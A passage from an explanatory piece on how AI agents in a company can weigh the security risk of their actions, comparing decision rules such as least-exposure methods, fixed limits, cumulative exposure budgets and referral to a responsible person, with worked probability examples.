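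That stops being true once the company cares about ruin. Suppose the small company's owner will accept at most a 1% chance of a ruinous breach each year. One three-day task uses up only 0.014%, so it easily passes. Now suppose the company's agents carry out 1,000 such tasks in a year, each opening a separate path that attackers could use independently. The chance of at least one ruinous breach is:

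1 − (1 − 0.000144)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

Together the tasks bring in $600,000 against an expected loss of $288,000, so their expected value is still positive. But their combined chance of compromise exceeds the owner's 1% limit, even though no single action came close to it. The combined chance would be lower if the paths all depended on the same flaw and attackers, because they would not be independent, like ten servers behind one gateway.

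A group of actions can also fail on expected value alone if agents work from an old snapshot of the system. Suppose 1,000 agents check their plans against Monday's network. In each of 500 pairs, one agent opens a connection while the other restores a flawed program behind it. Neither change helps attackers by itself, so every agent reports a $600 benefit and no added loss. If each completed pair creates a path with an expected loss of $2,900, the company gains $600,000 but takes on $1.45 million of expected loss. If the agents had rechecked their plans against the current network just before acting, they would have caught the second change in every pair.

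Ignoring small changes has a similar effect. If a checker ignores any increase in compromise probability below 0.001, agents could make 1,000 independent increases of 0.0009 each, which together would give attackers a 59% chance of success.

### Choosing the least exposing way

Several decision rules avoid some of these problems because they don't require the company to put benefits and losses in the same unit. One rule is that the agent uses the least exposing method that finishes the task. If a single analyst can prepare the sales report, the agent should open the database to one workstation instead of all 20. In the earlier example, where each of 20 employees has a 5% chance of opening a malicious page, opening it to one workstation adds about 0.02 to the compromise probability, less than a tenth of what opening it to all 20 would add. One workstation is the better choice at any attack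 rate and for any size of loss, so the agent doesn't need to know either figure.

The drawback is mostly lost time and convenience. The agent has to look for alternatives, and the analyst has to run queries that colleagues could have run themselves. Some limit on effort is also necessary, since few owners would want to pay for an extra hour of work to avoid $2 of expected loss. Setting that limit requires part of the original comparison.

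Some alternatives are also hard to rank. For example, exporting the sales records to a shared folder opens no new path to the database but creates a second copy of the records. The rule also has no provision for abandoning a task, so the agent would open the database to the whole internet if that were the only way to finish a trivial one.

### Separate limits

A company can also set limits that an action must not exceed, whatever its benefit. It might allow an increase in compromise probability of at most 0.1, an exposure window of at most seven days and no new readers of customer data. The agent's original plan meets the time limit but exceeds the probability limit because it adds 0.35. The plan for one workstation meets both limits, and it also meets the limit on new readers if the analyst is already allowed to read the records.

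Dai and colleagues explain that a single score can hide differences in risk between actions. Restarting a database and clearing a cache might each have a 70% chance of fixing a fault, but in their example the restart scores 0.70 for how widely its effects could spread, compared with 0.10 for clearing the cache, and is much harder to undo. Their repair system uses separate limits, so a good score on one measure can't make up for a dangerous score on another.

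The limits don't account for how much the task matters. The agent would have to refuse the original plan even if it were worth $600,000, and it could accept an increase of 0.099 for a task worth $6. The company also has to choose the limits. Setting one at 0.1 requires a judgment about how much exposure the company's work is worth, although the company makes that judgment once instead of for every task.

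### A cumulative exposure budget

Limits on single actions don't stop small increases from accumulating, so a company could also set a budget for the total. One simple unit is the increase in compromise probability multiplied by the number of days it lasts. Suppose the database has a budget of 2 units per quarter:

| Action | Units used |
|---|---|
| Open the database to all the workstations for three days | 1.05 |
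| Open it to one of 20 workstations for three days | 0.065 |
| Open it to all the workstations and forget to close it for a year | 128 |

Each quarter, the budget allows the original plan only once but the narrow version about 30 times. This gives agents a reason to choose narrow access and to clean up afterward. As long as each database has its own budget, no attack rate or dollar loss is needed. A shared budget would have to account for some databases being worth more than others.

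With a budget, the company might refuse an urgent task in March because thirty trivial requests used up the budget in January. Staff may also treat an unused budget as permission to take risks. The unit is also based on attackers arriving at a steady rate, so it would understate the danger of a short opening during a mass attack. Since changes can interact, the company should recalculate the total from the system's current state instead of adding up the agents' separate estimates.

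Budgets and individual limits work well together. Dai and colleagues train their system to keep the average rate of bad repairs within a budget, then check every proposed repair against its limits. An unusually risky repair can therefore fail the check even when plenty of the budget remains.

### Asking the person responsible

The agent can also leave the decision to a person. For the database, it could report that the plan would raise the compromise probability from 0.12 to 0.47 for three days, that the break-even point is one serious attack every ten years, and that opening one workstation would be much safer. It should send this to whoever is responsible for the database rather than to the manager who wants the sales report, because the manager gets the benefit but may not have to deal with a breach. If customer records are at risk, someone whose job is to protect customers should also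 take part in the decision.

If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a 15-minute review of the request costs $15. That is reasonable for a $600 task but more than twice the price of the average office task in Zhou and colleagues' data. *UpBench* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about human involvement in general. In its model, AI alone is best for low-value tasks, AI with human help for medium-value tasks, and people alone for very valuable or risky tasks.

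Referring more decisions to people doesn't necessarily make a system safer. One version of Dai and colleagues' system used a fixed threshold and referred 43.8% of its decisions, but 12.4% of its repairs failed or made things worse. The full version, which accounts for how busy the staff are and how critical the service is, referred decisions less often and made fewer bad repairs.

The person responsible may not know the attack rate any better than the agent does. They still have to decide whether a serious attack is likely more than once in ten years, and whether $600 is worth the risk of being wrong. But they can ask what the report is for, postpone it, or accept the risk on the company's behalf, which the agent has no authority to do.
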